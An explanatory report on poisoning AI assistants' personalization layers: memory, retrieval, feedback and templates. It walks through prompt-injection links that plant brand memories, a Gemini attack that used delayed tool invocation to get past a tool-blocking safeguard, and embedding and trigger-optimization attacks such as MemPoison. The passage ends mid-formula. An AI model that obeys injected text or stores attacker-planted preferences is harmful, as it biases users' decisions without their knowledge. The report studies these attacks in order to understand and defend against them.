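# Personalization poisoning in AI assistants: how memory, embeddings, feedback and prompt templates can be biased

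## How assistants are personalized and who can write to them

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Microsoft Copilot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it is given. On its own, the model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. To tailor answers to each user, developers give the model stored facts about the user, old conversations, and instructions about tone and format. They also train the model on what users have liked. The personalization layer is everything an assistant stores or learns in order to adapt its answers.

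Personalization poisoning means biasing an assistant by planting content or signals in its personalization layer that the user did not intend. The attacker need not be present when the biased answer appears, which may be weeks later and in reply to a question the attacker never saw. How much an attacker can bias the assistant depends on which parts of the layer outsiders can write to and how the planted material reaches the model.

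### One request, four parts

Marta, an invented user who owns a bakery, asks her assistant, "Which card reader should I buy for the shop?" Her question is nine words long, but the text that reaches the model is much longer.

It opens with standing instructions, some from the operator (the company that runs the application) and some from Marta's settings, where she once asked for short answers and prices in euros. A prompt template is fixed text that an application, a developer or the user's settings add to every request. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a user's custom instructions are direct guidance, whereas memory develops across conversations.

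An assistant also has a persistent memory, which holds the facts, preferences and instructions it keeps from one conversation to the next, such as that Marta has two employees and dislikes long contracts. Users don't ask for most of these entries. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied the ChatGPT histories that 80 users had donated and found 2,050 memory entries, spread over 65 of the users. Only 84 entries, about 4 percent, followed a message that explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, store or forget something, and ChatGPT saved the rest unprompted.

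That count comes from a keyword search, which misses requests worded differently. The trigger words that Dash and colleagues list are English, but 48 of the 80 participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. The participants were also regular users with at least 100 conversations each, and the data predate a redesign of ChatGPT's memory in June 2026. Still, only a great many missed requests would overturn a ratio of 96 to 4. An assistant that saves memories from conversations automatically can also save material that someone else has put into them.

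Marta has too many old chats, files and emails to include in the model's input, so the assistant needs retrieval, the selection of stored items for the current request. One common method uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. Closeness is often measured by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings. The software turns Marta's question into an embedding and picks the stored items nearest to it. Here it picks an email from a payment company about card fees. Marta did not write that email, and anyone who has her address could have sent it.

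Training on feedback changes the model itself rather than adding text to the request. Last month Marta gave a thumbs-up to an answer that praised her business plan. Her click was a preference signal, meaning a rating, choice or edit from which a system infers what users want. When a company trains a model on such signals, it also changes the answers other users get. OpenAI states that it may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on. By default, it does not train on content from business, enterprise or education workspaces.

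Write access differs a good deal from part to part:

| Part | User | Operator | Outsider | How long a change lasts | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Own settings | Template for the whole application | Only by getting the user or operator to adopt a text | Until somebody edits the text | One user, or everyone if the operator's template changes |
| Saved memories | By request, or simply by chatting | Rules for what the assistant saves | Through pages, documents or prompts that the assistant processes | Until deletion or an update | One user |
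| Retrieval by embedding | Chats and uploaded files | Choice of sources and search method | By email, shared document or web page | As long as the item stays in the store | One user, or everyone who shares the store |
| Training on feedback | Ratings, edits, chats | Choice of training data | By opening an account and giving feedback | Until later training undoes it | Every user of the model |

In workplace accounts, the employer has some of the operator's power. Owners of a Claude Team or Enterprise account can turn memory on for the organization, and turning it off deletes every member's entries at once. But they cannot view or edit what Claude remembers about an individual, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

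### Write, retrieve, use

A saved memory passes through three steps before it can affect an answer. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, express them in two equations. The first covers the conversation in which the memory arises:

M' = M ∪ W(U, M)

M is the user's memory bank before the conversation. U is the user's input, which has two components: the query, and any context that comes with it, such as a web page or an attached file. W is the memory writer, which looks at the input and the existing bank and produces new memories. The sign ∪ means that these join the old ones, and M' is the enlarged bank. The second equation covers some later conversation:

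y = G(U', R(U', M'))

Here U' is the new input, R is the mechanism that retrieves memories from the bank, G is the language model, and y is the response it generates.

Poisoned content enters through U. Suppose that in May Marta asks for a summary of a supplier's web page. W processes both her query and the page, which the supplier wrote. An attacker who controls the page needs no access to the memory bank, the model or the later conversation.

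For the attack to succeed, the writer must then store the planted memory, retrieval must select it later, and the model must act on it. The injection rate is the share of attempts in which the planted memory is in the bank afterwards. The retrieval rate is the share of those stored memories that come up in a later conversation. The adversarial usage rate is the share of conversations with a retrieved planted memory in which the assistant behaves as the attacker intended. Because each rate is conditional on the step before it, multiplying the three gives the success rate of the whole attack, provided they describe the same memories and conversations. If each were 80 percent, the attack would succeed about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), so a high injection rate alone is a poor guide to how many answers change.

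The first equation is a simplification because it only adds memories. Real products also revise and delete them, so a planted memory may not last until the next relevant question.

The writer W can be built in two ways. In the first, the conversational model saves memories itself by calling a tool, a function that the surrounding software provides. ChatGPT's tool was called "bio", and Dash and colleagues found their 2,050 entries by searching the donated histories for traces of it. In the second, the model only answers, and a separate memory manager reads the exchange and selects what to keep. Mem0, a memory system that developers can add to an assistant, works this way.

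With a tool, the same model reads the hostile page and writes the memory. A manager adds a second reading, but it may run in the background. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that by then the hostile content is already in the system, and no defence can act immediately. In their tests, injection rates were still lower with a manager for all six models. They tried 500 pairings of a document with a false memory about the user's preferences, beliefs or desired behaviour. The injection rate on GPT-5.5 was 99.8 percent with a tool and 75.0 percent with a manager, which is still unsafe. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 64.2 and 13.6 percent. The tests used reconstructions of memory systems rather than the products themselves.

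Retrieval, R, also varies. The simplest method gives the model every stored memory each time, so it includes all the useful facts and any planted ones, whatever Marta asks. Another method has a second model read the bank and pick the entries relevant to the request. When Pulipaka and colleagues tested such a selector, it picked the planted memory for 90 to 98 percent of questions on a related subject and for only 3 to 18 percent of unrelated ones. Similarity search, the method in Mem0, ranks the memories by how close their embeddings are to the question's and takes the top few. It doesn't check whether a memory is true or where it came from, so an entry worded much like the questions Marta tends to ask will rank high.

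### Prompt injection and what persistence adds

Most routes to a false memory begin with prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an outside source as an instruction. Simon Willison coined the term in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters a database command in a field meant for data. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the architecture of language models. The operator's instructions, Marta's question and the supplier's page reach the model as one sequence of text, and the model cannot reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted material.

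In direct injection, the attacker is the person typing. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves text in a web page, document or email, and the victim is the user whose assistant later opens it. A single page can affect every user whose assistant retrieves it, so reaching a thousand victims takes the attacker no more work than reaching one.

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described three ways to poison an assistant's memory. A link can open the assistant with a prompt already filled in, a document, email or web page can carry hidden instructions, or an attacker can persuade the user to paste in a prompt that alters memory. Links and pasted prompts are difficult to defend against because the attacker's text arrives as user input, so a filter that distrusts only documents and web pages would miss it.

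Memory lets an attacker inject text once and influence many later conversations, instead of having to inject it again for each one. Pulipaka and colleagues give the example of a marketing page that leads an assistant to store a false preference for "Brand X drinks", which then biases later shopping conversations. If Marta's assistant picks up a false preference in May and she asks about equipment ten times before Christmas, that one exposure has ten chances to bias an answer, even if the page went offline in June.

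How often planted text can influence an assistant depends on where the text is stored. Brodt and colleagues distinguish two forms of persistence. In retrieval-dependent persistence, the text stays in an email, document or calendar invitation and returns only when a query makes that item relevant. In retrieval-independent persistence, the text has entered the assistant's own long-term memory, such as ChatGPT's memories or Gemini's saved information, and is present in every session. They conclude that this second form guarantees reactivation. However, the model may still ignore the text, and the text is always present only if the product puts its whole memory into every conversation, which the companies' current pages no longer clearly support.

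### How the four products work now

Company pages describe intended behaviour, which differs by plan and region, and actual behaviour can stray from it. OpenAI's documentation held that ChatGPT would not remember sensitive information unless asked. Dash and colleagues nonetheless classed 7 percent of their entries as data in the specially protected categories of EU privacy law, most often health. (GPT-4o did the classing, and it agreed with human annotators only 74 percent of the time on a sample of 100, so the figure is rough.)

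ChatGPT's memory has changed the most. According to OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, the original feature of April 2024 saved memories only during a conversation, on strong cues such as a request to remember. In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that draws on past chats to build up a picture of the user. The June 2026 release uses a more capable version of this process to keep a broad summary up to date, though some users can switch back to the older list of separate entries. Besides past chats and saved memories, OpenAI names custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. ChatGPT selects what seems relevant and does not search the user's history for every response, although in *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* OpenAI still recommends saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind. Memory can also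 shape the queries that ChatGPT sends to a web search, so a planted preference could skew the evidence behind an answer as well as its wording.

Claude has moved in the opposite direction, from periodic summaries to saving memories during the chat. Its older design, which some Enterprise customers still have, summarizes past chats every 24 hours and adds the summary to every new conversation outside a project. Anthropic says the current design saves individual topics while the user chats, either unprompted or on request, and gives each project its own memory. Deleting a conversation does not remove the memories that came from it. On paid plans, Claude can also retrieve past chats through a search that is visible in the conversation. In May 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues classed ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as assistants in which the model itself writes the memories. Claude's current design still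 fits that description, but ChatGPT now relies on background synthesis. Their comparison of tools with managers is still informative about the two designs, but readers can't assume from a brand name that its figures apply to today's product.

Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains that users can enter information in their settings or ask Gemini in a chat to remember it. A separate setting lets Gemini pick up details and preferences from earlier conversations, and is on by default according to Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*. Where the "Personal Intelligence" feature is available, Google says the system determines whether custom instructions, past chats or connected Google apps could help with an answer. Gemini Live, the spoken version, once had no access to saved information, but 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past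 chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026) reports that it can now use memories of past chats and data from some apps.

Gemini also accepts memories from rival products. Google's *Make the switch* instructs users to ask their old assistant for a summary of their preferences and paste the reply into Gemini, which stores the details. Claude has a similar import feature, which is still experimental. If someone had planted a preference in the old assistant, the summary could include it, and the user would then give it to the new assistant themselves.

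Microsoft says the least about how its product works. Microsoft 365 Copilot keeps saved facts across sessions, and users can view and remove them in the personalization settings. This description comes from a February 2026 security article, not a product manual, and doesn't cover how Copilot chooses which saved facts to use.

### Drift and poisoning

An assistant can become wrong about its user even without an attacker. What the user wants can also genuinely change, which is called preference drift. For example, Marta cared most about low monthly fees in spring, but after a summer of long queues, she says she wants the fastest card reader on the market. An assistant that adapts to her new preference is working properly.

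Memory drift is a growing gap between what an assistant's memory makes it do and what the user wants. It can happen with or without an attacker. OpenAI describes a user who once asked for a dinner recommendation in Singapore. ChatGPT saved a memory that was accurate at the time, but when the user asked for takeaway food after the trip, it suggested restaurants in Singapore. Preference drift can produce the same gap. If Marta's assistant keeps recommending the lowest fee after she has changed her mind, her memory bank is out of date.

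Memory poisoning is personalization poisoning aimed at persistent memory, and it is defined by where the entry came from. If the supplier's page in May had caused the assistant to record that Marta prefers that supplier's card readers, the preference would have come from the supplier. It would appear in her memory bank as one more short sentence about her, next to the entries about her two employees and her dislike of long contracts.

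## Poisoning attempts and demonstrations in deployed assistants

Marta's supplier is invented, but real companies do try to poison the memory of other people's AI assistants to promote themselves. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers published a count of these attempts, which they call "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

### Fifty prompts from 31 companies

For 60 days the researchers reviewed links to AI assistants found in email traffic. They identified 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, meant to make an assistant remember a company, usually as a trusted or authoritative source. Microsoft's opening summary gives "over 50" prompts and 14 industries, while the body of the post gives 50 and "more than a dozen", but this difference is minor. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, makes a worse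 error by giving the number of companies as "over 50". A language model generated that summary, which seems to report the number of prompts as the number of companies.

The industries include finance, health, legal services, business software, marketing, and food and recipe sites. Microsoft reports that every case involved a real business, not a hacker or scammer. One of the businesses sold security products. Another prompt promoted a web domain easily confused with a well-known site.

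Most of the prompts Microsoft reproduces combine a request to summarize a page with a second request to remember the company. In some, the second request is only to cite the company in future. In the most aggressive ones, it is to store whole passages of marketing copy, including product features and selling points. Microsoft also worries that an assistant that has learned to trust a site might extend that trust to comments that strangers post there. This is plausible, but Microsoft reports no test of it.

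The researchers classified memory poisoning using MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. They assigned it the code AML.T0080, and more specifically AML.T0080.000, "AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory". They also added codes for prompt injection and for getting a user to click a malicious link. Security teams can use the codes to group similar incidents, but the codes don't show how common or harmful a technique is.

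### How the link works

Suppose Marta is reading a blog post by a company that sells card readers. Under the headline is a button labelled "Summarize with AI".

1. The company has written the button's link in advance. It starts with the web address of an assistant, followed by a question mark, the name of a parameter (often just the letter q) and the full text of a prompt, encoded so that it can travel inside a web address.
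2. Marta clicks. Her browser opens the assistant, where she is already logged in.
3. The assistant's website reads the parameter and puts the text into the box where Marta would normally type.
4. The prompt runs. Marta gets her summary, and the assistant may also save a memory that the company is a trusted source on payment equipment.
5. Some weeks later she asks which card reader to buy. If the assistant retrieves that memory, it may favour the company.

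In the equation for writing memories, the company's text enters U as part of the query, so the web page itself doesn't have to contain any poisoning text.

Microsoft describes the third and fourth steps in two slightly different ways. In one passage the link fills the input field, and in others the prompt executes on the click. If Marta has to press "send" herself, she can read the prompt first and might notice the second request. If the prompt runs at once, she can see it beforehand only by inspecting the link, for example by resting the pointer on the button until the browser displays the full address.

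To illustrate the attack, Microsoft's researchers set up a fictional website with such a button. After the click, an assistant they describe only as popular listed the site in its saved memories as a trusted source for future recommendations. The researchers give no example of this entry changing a later answer.

### CiteMET and the case for it

Microsoft traced the trend to free tools and named two of them, a code package called CiteMET and a web page called AI Share URL Creator. Both come from a marketing method that its inventor described openly.

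*Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* (Yesilyurt, June 2025) presents the CiteMET method, short for "Cited, Memorable, Effective, Trackable", as a response to falling traffic from Google. Yesilyurt compares it to building an email list, where each click adds one more person whose assistant has been exposed to the brand. He suggests that online shops run a campaign before Black Friday, so that customers' assistants already have the shop in memory when customers start asking what to buy. His post offers a link generator and a WordPress plugin. The generator's page, *AI Share Button URL Creator*, advertises a stronger presence for the brand "in AI memory".

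Three days later, Yesilyurt (2025) wrote in *CiteMET Method Part 2* that he had expected the idea to get a few dozen shares and that hundreds of people had commented or contacted him. The trade publication Search Engine Journal also recommended buttons that open an assistant with a request to summarize an article.

The code package has a different maintainer. Berry (2025), in *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons*, explains that a website owner supplies a page address and a brand name, and the package generates a link for each major assistant. His sample template includes the request to remember the brand as an expert. Berry's firm, LLMrefs, has a commercial interest in the subject, since the package description on Pkg Stats' *citemet* presents LLMrefs as a service for tracking how brands rank in AI search.

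Berry defends the buttons on the grounds that they give readers a useful summary or analysis of the page. Yesilyurt adds that every indexed website already feeds language models, and that his method only gives publishers control over how their content first reaches assistants. Both arguments have some merit when the prompt contains only a request for a summary, as many of Yesilyurt's examples for shops, news sites and recipe blogs do. But his five basic examples, one for each assistant, also contain wording meant to attach authority to his website or secure future citations. A reader who clicks "Summarize" has agreed to a summary, but the button doesn't disclose that she is also recommending the publisher to her assistant.

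Yesilyurt's evidence does not establish that the method works as advertised. It consists of screenshots of visits from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, and of one ChatGPT response, with no comparison to buttons that lack the memory request. This is a serious gap, because a summary button can bring visitors back to the site even if the assistant saves nothing to memory. A reader clicks the button, ChatGPT summarizes the page and links to it, and the reader follows the link. The website's statistics then record a visit from ChatGPT. Berry recommends measuring such visits with tracking tags, which has the same weakness.

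Both men also invite readers to ask ChatGPT which web pages they have recently reviewed. A correct list would show that ChatGPT can recall old conversations, but not that it prefers the websites on the list.

Berry also claims that shared conversations may enter training data and so carry a brand into future models. Companies do train on some users' chats, as OpenAI's settings show, but Berry gives no evidence that a brand has benefited this way.

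The tools help explain Microsoft's findings. If a template already includes the memory request, a small company can end up using it just by installing a plugin and typing in its name. Some of the 31 companies may have planned a campaign against their readers' assistants, while others may hardly have read the prompt. Microsoft doesn't distinguish between these cases, and the result is the same for a reader who clicks.

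### What the count leaves out

Microsoft's figure of 50 is a count of wordings, and a single wording could appear on one page or on thousands. Microsoft does not report how many emails, web pages or recipients were involved. It also does not report how many links to assistants it reviewed in total, so readers cannot calculate the share that contained a memory request.

There are no figures for clicks either, but the post includes a search that other organizations can run to find which of their users clicked on a suspicious link.

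How many people are affected depends on a chain of numbers:

affected users = n × c × i × r × a

Here n is the number of people who see such a link, and c is the share who click it and let the prompt run. The other three factors are the injection rate, the retrieval rate and the adversarial usage rate. If, for example, 10,000 people see a link, 1 percent click, and each of the other three rates is 80 percent, about 51 people get a biased answer in a relevant later conversation. If only the injection rate changes, to 10 percent, about 6 do. Microsoft's published data supply none of the five values. Yesilyurt, a marketer guessing about his own product, expects c to be "relatively low".

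Microsoft acknowledges that the effect of the prompts varied between assistants and changed over time. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour in its own Copilot. ChatGPT's memory has also changed since then, moving to background summaries in June 2026, so even a precise injection rate from February would need to be measured again.

On the other hand, 31 is probably too low as a count of companies that try this. These links also appear outside email, and the count would miss a button that nobody ever sends by email. Keyword searches miss some links too. Microsoft published a search that looks for seven English terms, including "remember", "trusted" and "cite", in links to a list of assistants. It would miss a prompt in German, as well as the links that Berry's guide builds for Gemini, Grok and Google's AI Mode, which use other parameters or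 web addresses. Microsoft doesn't say that it used this search for its own count, but any count based on keywords and known addresses has similar gaps.

Outsiders cannot check the classification because Microsoft does not name the companies or publish the full set of prompts. But it is hard to see anything but promotion in the published examples, such as a request to remember a company as the leading source in its field, placed behind a button offering a summary.

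The best-known part of the post is a story about a chief financial officer who asks his assistant to compare cloud providers. It strongly recommends a firm called Relecloud, and he commits millions to a contract, having forgotten that he clicked a summary button weeks before. Microsoft labels the story hypothetical and the company fictitious, but confusingly insists a few lines later that this "isn't a thought experiment". Microsoft observed companies planting prompts in such buttons, but it did not observe a purchase, a changed recommendation or a loss. Nor did it observe the harms in its scenarios about a ruined small business and a parent who gets bad advice about an online game.

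### Later sightings

Companies were still using the technique after Microsoft's report. Reflectiz's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* describes two live cases. In the first, a firm that sells consent-management software, which asks website visitors for permission to use their data, had placed summary buttons for four assistants across its blog. Without asking readers' consent, the firm used a hidden prompt in the buttons to tell the assistant to mark the article as a source of expertise for future reference.

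In the second, more troubling case, a web security software vendor put "ask AI" buttons on the pages where it compared itself with competitors, and invited readers not to take its word for it. The prompt behind the Grok button told Grok to summarize only the vendor's own page and to save the vendor as a trusted source on security. A reader looking for a second opinion would have received a summary of the vendor's own claims. The same prompt appeared on every comparison page with only the competitor's name changed, so a count of distinct prompts is a poor guide to the number of pages.

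Reflectiz sells a service that monitors websites for such links, so it has a reason to stress the danger. It concedes that most pre-filled links are harmless, and it treats a leading question about a product as ordinary, if aggressive, marketing. It considers a link poisoning when it changes memory without the user's knowledge, which fits the definition of personalization poisoning. Like Microsoft, Reflectiz found prompts, but it reports no test of their effect on an assistant. It illustrates its claim that the effect "lasts indefinitely" with imagined dialogues. Neither company names the firms, so it is unclear whether the two cases are among Microsoft's 31.

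Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, ran a much larger search for hostile text in web pages. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 version of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. Tutorials and news articles use the same phrases, so two reviewers checked the matches, some in groups and some one by one. Of 27,860 matches in the archive, 12,075 were real injections, spread over 9,676 pages but only 285 hosts, or about one host in 87,000. Two search engines for internet-connected machines turned up more injections, bringing the total to 15,387.

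Most of these injections are unrelated to recommendations. About 4,000 are meant to protect a site's content from AI systems and about 3,000 to expose automated visitors, but about 1,500 are meant to manipulate reputations. On one host, 540 pages included text that described the page as the authoritative source on its topic and instructed the model to trust no other. This is close to what Microsoft found, but the text is meant to influence whichever model is reading the page and includes no request to store anything.

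Khodayari and colleagues tested injections on 13 models in 5,200 trials and found that the models rarely followed them. Compliance reached at most 8 percent, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent when the page kept its structure, which let the model distinguish a heading from a hidden comment. These rates are for a single summary, so they don't measure how often a memory prompt succeeds when it arrives as the user's own request.

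This search also does not confirm or correct Microsoft's count. It relied mostly on phrases that try to override instructions, and Berry's guide advises marketers against such wording on the grounds that AI platforms detect and ignore it. A typical CiteMET prompt is a polite request inside a link, so the search would often miss it. The Common Crawl archive also skips websites that require a login, including most social media, as Google notes in describing a similar survey.

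### Search engines change their rules

Two search companies now forbid some of this. Microsoft rewrote Bing's guidelines for website owners in February 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, the old version mentioned prompt injection briefly at the end, while the new one has a full section on it that covers attempts to interfere with the language models behind Bing and Copilot.

Google's spam policies, which prohibit attempts to deceive users or manipulate search results, now also cover attempts to manipulate AI-generated responses in Google Search. PPC Land reports that Google added this on 15 May 2026 as a clarification and introduced no new rules. Sites that break the policies may rank lower or disappear from the results. A spam update in June began to enforce the policies, but Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* points to a difficulty.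 In a Cornell Tech preprint, a single comment planted by someone other than the page's owner could change what an AI system recommended, so penalizing the page may punish the wrong party.

The larger problem for memory poisoning is scope, because Google's rule is about responses in Google Search. A button that opens ChatGPT and leaves an entry in its memory does not affect Google's results or AI answers, so the rule as worded does not seem to cover it. A link to Google's AI Mode would fit the rule better. Bing's version comes closer to covering these buttons because it includes Copilot. Search engines could still strongly deter companies from installing the buttons by penalizing the button itself. Most of these companies depend on search rankings, as both Yesilyurt and Berry admit, so a penalty could hurt them more than the button helps.

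### Planting a memory in Gemini

Security researcher Johann Rehberger tested on Gemini whether a planted memory changes an answer in a real product, which field counts can't establish. He published the result in 2025 on his blog, Embrace The Red, as *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. At that time, only paying subscribers to Gemini Advanced had the memory feature.

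Gemini already had a defence that generally blocked sensitive tools while it was processing outside material, and this appeared to include the tool that saves memories. A direct instruction in a document to save a memory would therefore fail. Rehberger got around the defence by separating the instruction from its execution, a technique he calls delayed tool invocation.

He uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked for a summary. Hidden instructions in the document made Gemini add a conditional instruction to the summary, telling Gemini to save certain facts about the user if he replied with one of a few common words. The summary ended by asking whether he wanted more information. When he answered "yes", Gemini treated the instruction as his own request and saved the facts. "No" was also a trigger word, so declining the offer would also have made Gemini save them.

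In the deliberately silly entries, Rehberger had a nickname, was 102 years old, liked ice cream and cookies, and believed the earth is flat. When he then asked Gemini how old he was, it answered from the planted entry. Gemini had therefore stored, retrieved and used the false memory in a live product. Rehberger does not report how many attempts he needed, so the success rate is unknown.

An attentive user could have caught the attack at two points. The conditional instruction appeared in the middle of the visible summary, though fewer users would notice it in a long one. Gemini also displayed a notice with a link to the saved information whenever it stored something.

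Rehberger reported the problem to Google in December 2024. Google rated both its likelihood and its impact as low, but said in the ticket that the product team might still fix it. Rehberger promised to update his post if that happened, and he has noted no fix there. He objects that the effect on an individual can be significant even if such attacks are rare. This is compatible with Google's rating, which was of the overall risk. But the impact depends heavily on what the attacker stores. A false nickname is a prank, whereas a false preference for one pension provider could cost the user money for years.

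Google's rating is harder to accept given the technique's history. Rehberger noticed delayed invocation while testing Bard, Gemini's predecessor, and reported it more than a year before the memory attack. He described it in an earlier post, Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*. Techzine reports that Google responded to earlier attacks by limiting Gemini's ability to display links, which closed the known way of sending a user's data to an attacker. Google took no further steps against the underlying weakness. Limiting links was a reasonable fix for data theft, but it doesn't stop a planted memory, which works without any data leaving the conversation.

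Techzine reports that Rehberger used a similar attack in September 2024 to get ChatGPT to treat its user as 102 years old, and that Google and other developers then restricted long-term memory. The Gemini attack worked despite such restrictions. But it is now nearly two years old, and Google and OpenAI have since rebuilt or extended their memory features, so it does not show that the same document would work today.

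With both the summary buttons and Rehberger's document, the assistant saves the memory because the request seems to come from the user. A user who uses the button submits the attacker's words, while in Rehberger's attack the user says "yes" to a harmless question and the assistant attaches the attacker's instruction to that reply. Allowing only the user to change memory therefore doesn't prevent poisoning if the assistant can't tell which requests are the user's own.

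### The missing success rate

Microsoft's count shows that companies try to plant memories, and Rehberger's test showed that a planted memory could change an answer in a real product. How often an ordinary user ends up with a planted memory and a biased answer remains unknown. The two findings can't be combined to estimate this, because the companies used links, Rehberger used a document, and the assistants they targeted may have responded differently.

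The companies that run the assistants are best placed to find out. They could record which conversations begin with a pre-filled link, whether the assistant then saves a memory, and how often it later retrieves that memory. To learn whether the memory changed an answer, they would have to regenerate the answer without it and compare the two.

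## Experiments that manipulate embeddings and retrieval

When an assistant selects memories by similarity search, a planted memory has to outrank most of the user's own to reach the model. An attacker usually can't see the user's memories, but can choose the words of the planted one.

### Cosine similarity and top-k retrieval

For two embeddings, u and v, cosine similarity is:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

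The numerator is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and the denominator is the product of the two embeddings' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and the denominator is 5 × 5 = 25, so the similarity is 0.96. Doubling every number in one embedding doesn't change the similarity, which depends only on direction. Similarity ranges from −1 to 1. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers instead of two.

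In top-k retrieval, the software scores every stored memory against the question and passes the k highest to the model. Piehl, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *ER-MIA*, write the rule as:

R(q, M) = Top-k over m in M of cos(φ(q), φ(m))

Here q is the question, M is the memory bank, φ is the embedding model, and k is the number of memories retrieved, which the developer chooses. This basic form has no minimum score, so if k is five, the model receives five memories even when none is relevant.

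Suppose Marta asks which card reader to buy, and her memory bank holds three genuine memories. "Wants low monthly fees" scores 0.62 against her question, "dislikes long contracts" scores 0.58, and "has two employees" scores 0.41. A supplier has planted a fourth memory, which says she likes its products and scores 0.49. (All scores in this example are invented.) With k = 2, the model receives only the memories about fees and contracts. The supplier then rewords its memory to mention choosing a card reader for a small shop, which raises the score to 0.71. The model now receives the planted memory and the one about fees, but not the one about contracts. It therefore answers with a false preference and without Marta's dislike of long contracts, which helps the supplier because it sells three-year contracts.

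The supplier changed the embedding by changing the text, without tampering with the embedding model or the stored numbers. Most attacks on embeddings work this way. With k = 3, the supplier's first wording would have been enough, since 0.49 is higher than 0.41.

### Rewording a memory for future questions

The supplier has to reword its sentence without knowing what Marta will ask. In their study of planted memories, Pulipaka and colleagues handle this by guessing a set of likely questions, Q, and looking for the wording with the highest average similarity to them:

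best wording = the m̃ in C(m) that maximizes (1/|Q|) × Σ cos(e(m̃), e(q)), summed over all q in Q

C(m) is the set of rewordings that keep the meaning of the original memory m, and e is the attacker's embedding model. One language model proposes up to 100 paraphrases over five rounds. Each time, it receives the questions that the best candidate is near and those it is far from. Another model rejects any paraphrase that changes the meaning. If none passes, the attacker keeps the original sentence.

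The winning versions tend to use many synonyms, describe a whole task instead of a single fact, or replace a statement about the user with something the user might type. Some would look odd in a list of memories, where most entries are short facts.

Maximizing the average score can be the wrong goal, though. One wording might score 0.80, 0.40 and 0.30 against three questions, while another scores 0.55 against all three. The second has the higher average, 0.55 to 0.50, so an attacker using the formula would choose it. But if Marta's own memories take the top places with scores of about 0.60, the assistant never retrieves the second wording, while it retrieves the first for one of the three questions. The formula leaves out competing memories because the attacker can't see them.

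### How many memories to retrieve

Pulipaka and colleagues also tested how much k matters. They put each planted memory into a bank of 40 to 60 memories and retrieved either the top 15 or the top 5. For memories about the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details, the results were:

| Later question | k = 15 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| On a related subject | 97–99% retrieved | 90–92% retrieved |
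| On an unrelated subject | 34–44% retrieved | 3–6% retrieved |

The ranges cover six assistant models, with 100 test conversations of each kind. Chance explains most of the high figures for unrelated questions at k = 15, because 15 memories drawn at random from a bank of 40 to 60 would include any given one 25 to 38 percent of the time. Five random draws would include it 8 to 13 percent of the time, so at k = 5 the planted memory came up less often than it would have by chance.

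A small k therefore keeps a planted memory out of unrelated conversations but hardly protects the ones the attacker is targeting. It also hurts performance on questions that require combining several memories. When Piehl and colleagues raised k from 10 to 30 in an unpoisoned memory system, its score on these questions rose from 19.5 to 23.2 out of 100.

By contrast, similarity search retrieved planted memories about how an assistant should carry out tasks, such as where to send finished files, for 98 to 99 percent of unrelated requests, even at k = 5. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute this to the similarity in meaning between requests to an agent (an assistant that takes actions with tools) and instructions about how to work. Their test design probably contributed. They made the unrelated requests by shuffling tasks between test cases, so every request was still office work, whereas the unrelated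 questions in the first test were based on real chatbot conversations on many subjects. A language model choosing the entries made this mistake far less often, so the problem is specific to ranking by similarity.

### Triggers and selective memory

Other attacks tie the planted memory to a trigger, a short string that causes the assistant to retrieve the memory whenever the string appears in a later request. AgentPoison (2024), the best-known early example, assumes that the attacker can write directly to the database, which outsiders normally can't do with a consumer assistant.

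Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, adapted AgentPoison so that it had to work through conversation. The attack succeeded for 72 percent of requests containing the trigger on a personal assistant that stored text word for word, but for only 2 percent on one that used Mem0. Mem0 is a selective memory system, which extracts facts from a conversation and rewrites them before saving. Wang and colleagues found three ways this defeats an ordinary trigger. The system may discard the trigger as noise because it is unrelated to the surrounding sentence. It may save the trigger and the false claim as separate memories, so a later request retrieves only the trigger. It may also rephrase the trigger, so the stored version no longer matches the one in the request.

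Wang and colleagues' attack, MemPoison, has a countermeasure for each. A linking sentence makes the false claim depend on the trigger, so that the writer treats the two as a single fact. The trigger also resembles the name of a person, place or organization, because language models tend to copy names exactly when they rewrite a text, since changing a name would change the meaning. The attacker finds a suitable trigger by replacing its tokens (words or pieces of words) one at a time, favouring replacements that a name-recognition program would label as part of a name.

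The remaining choice between candidates depends on where they put the text in embedding space. The attacker combines the trigger with many ordinary sentences, embeds the results and computes two penalties. The first is the average squared distance of these embeddings from their common centre, which is small when they form a tight cluster. The second compares each embedding x with the centres c of several groups of ordinary text:

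penalty = max(0, δ − ‖x − c‖)

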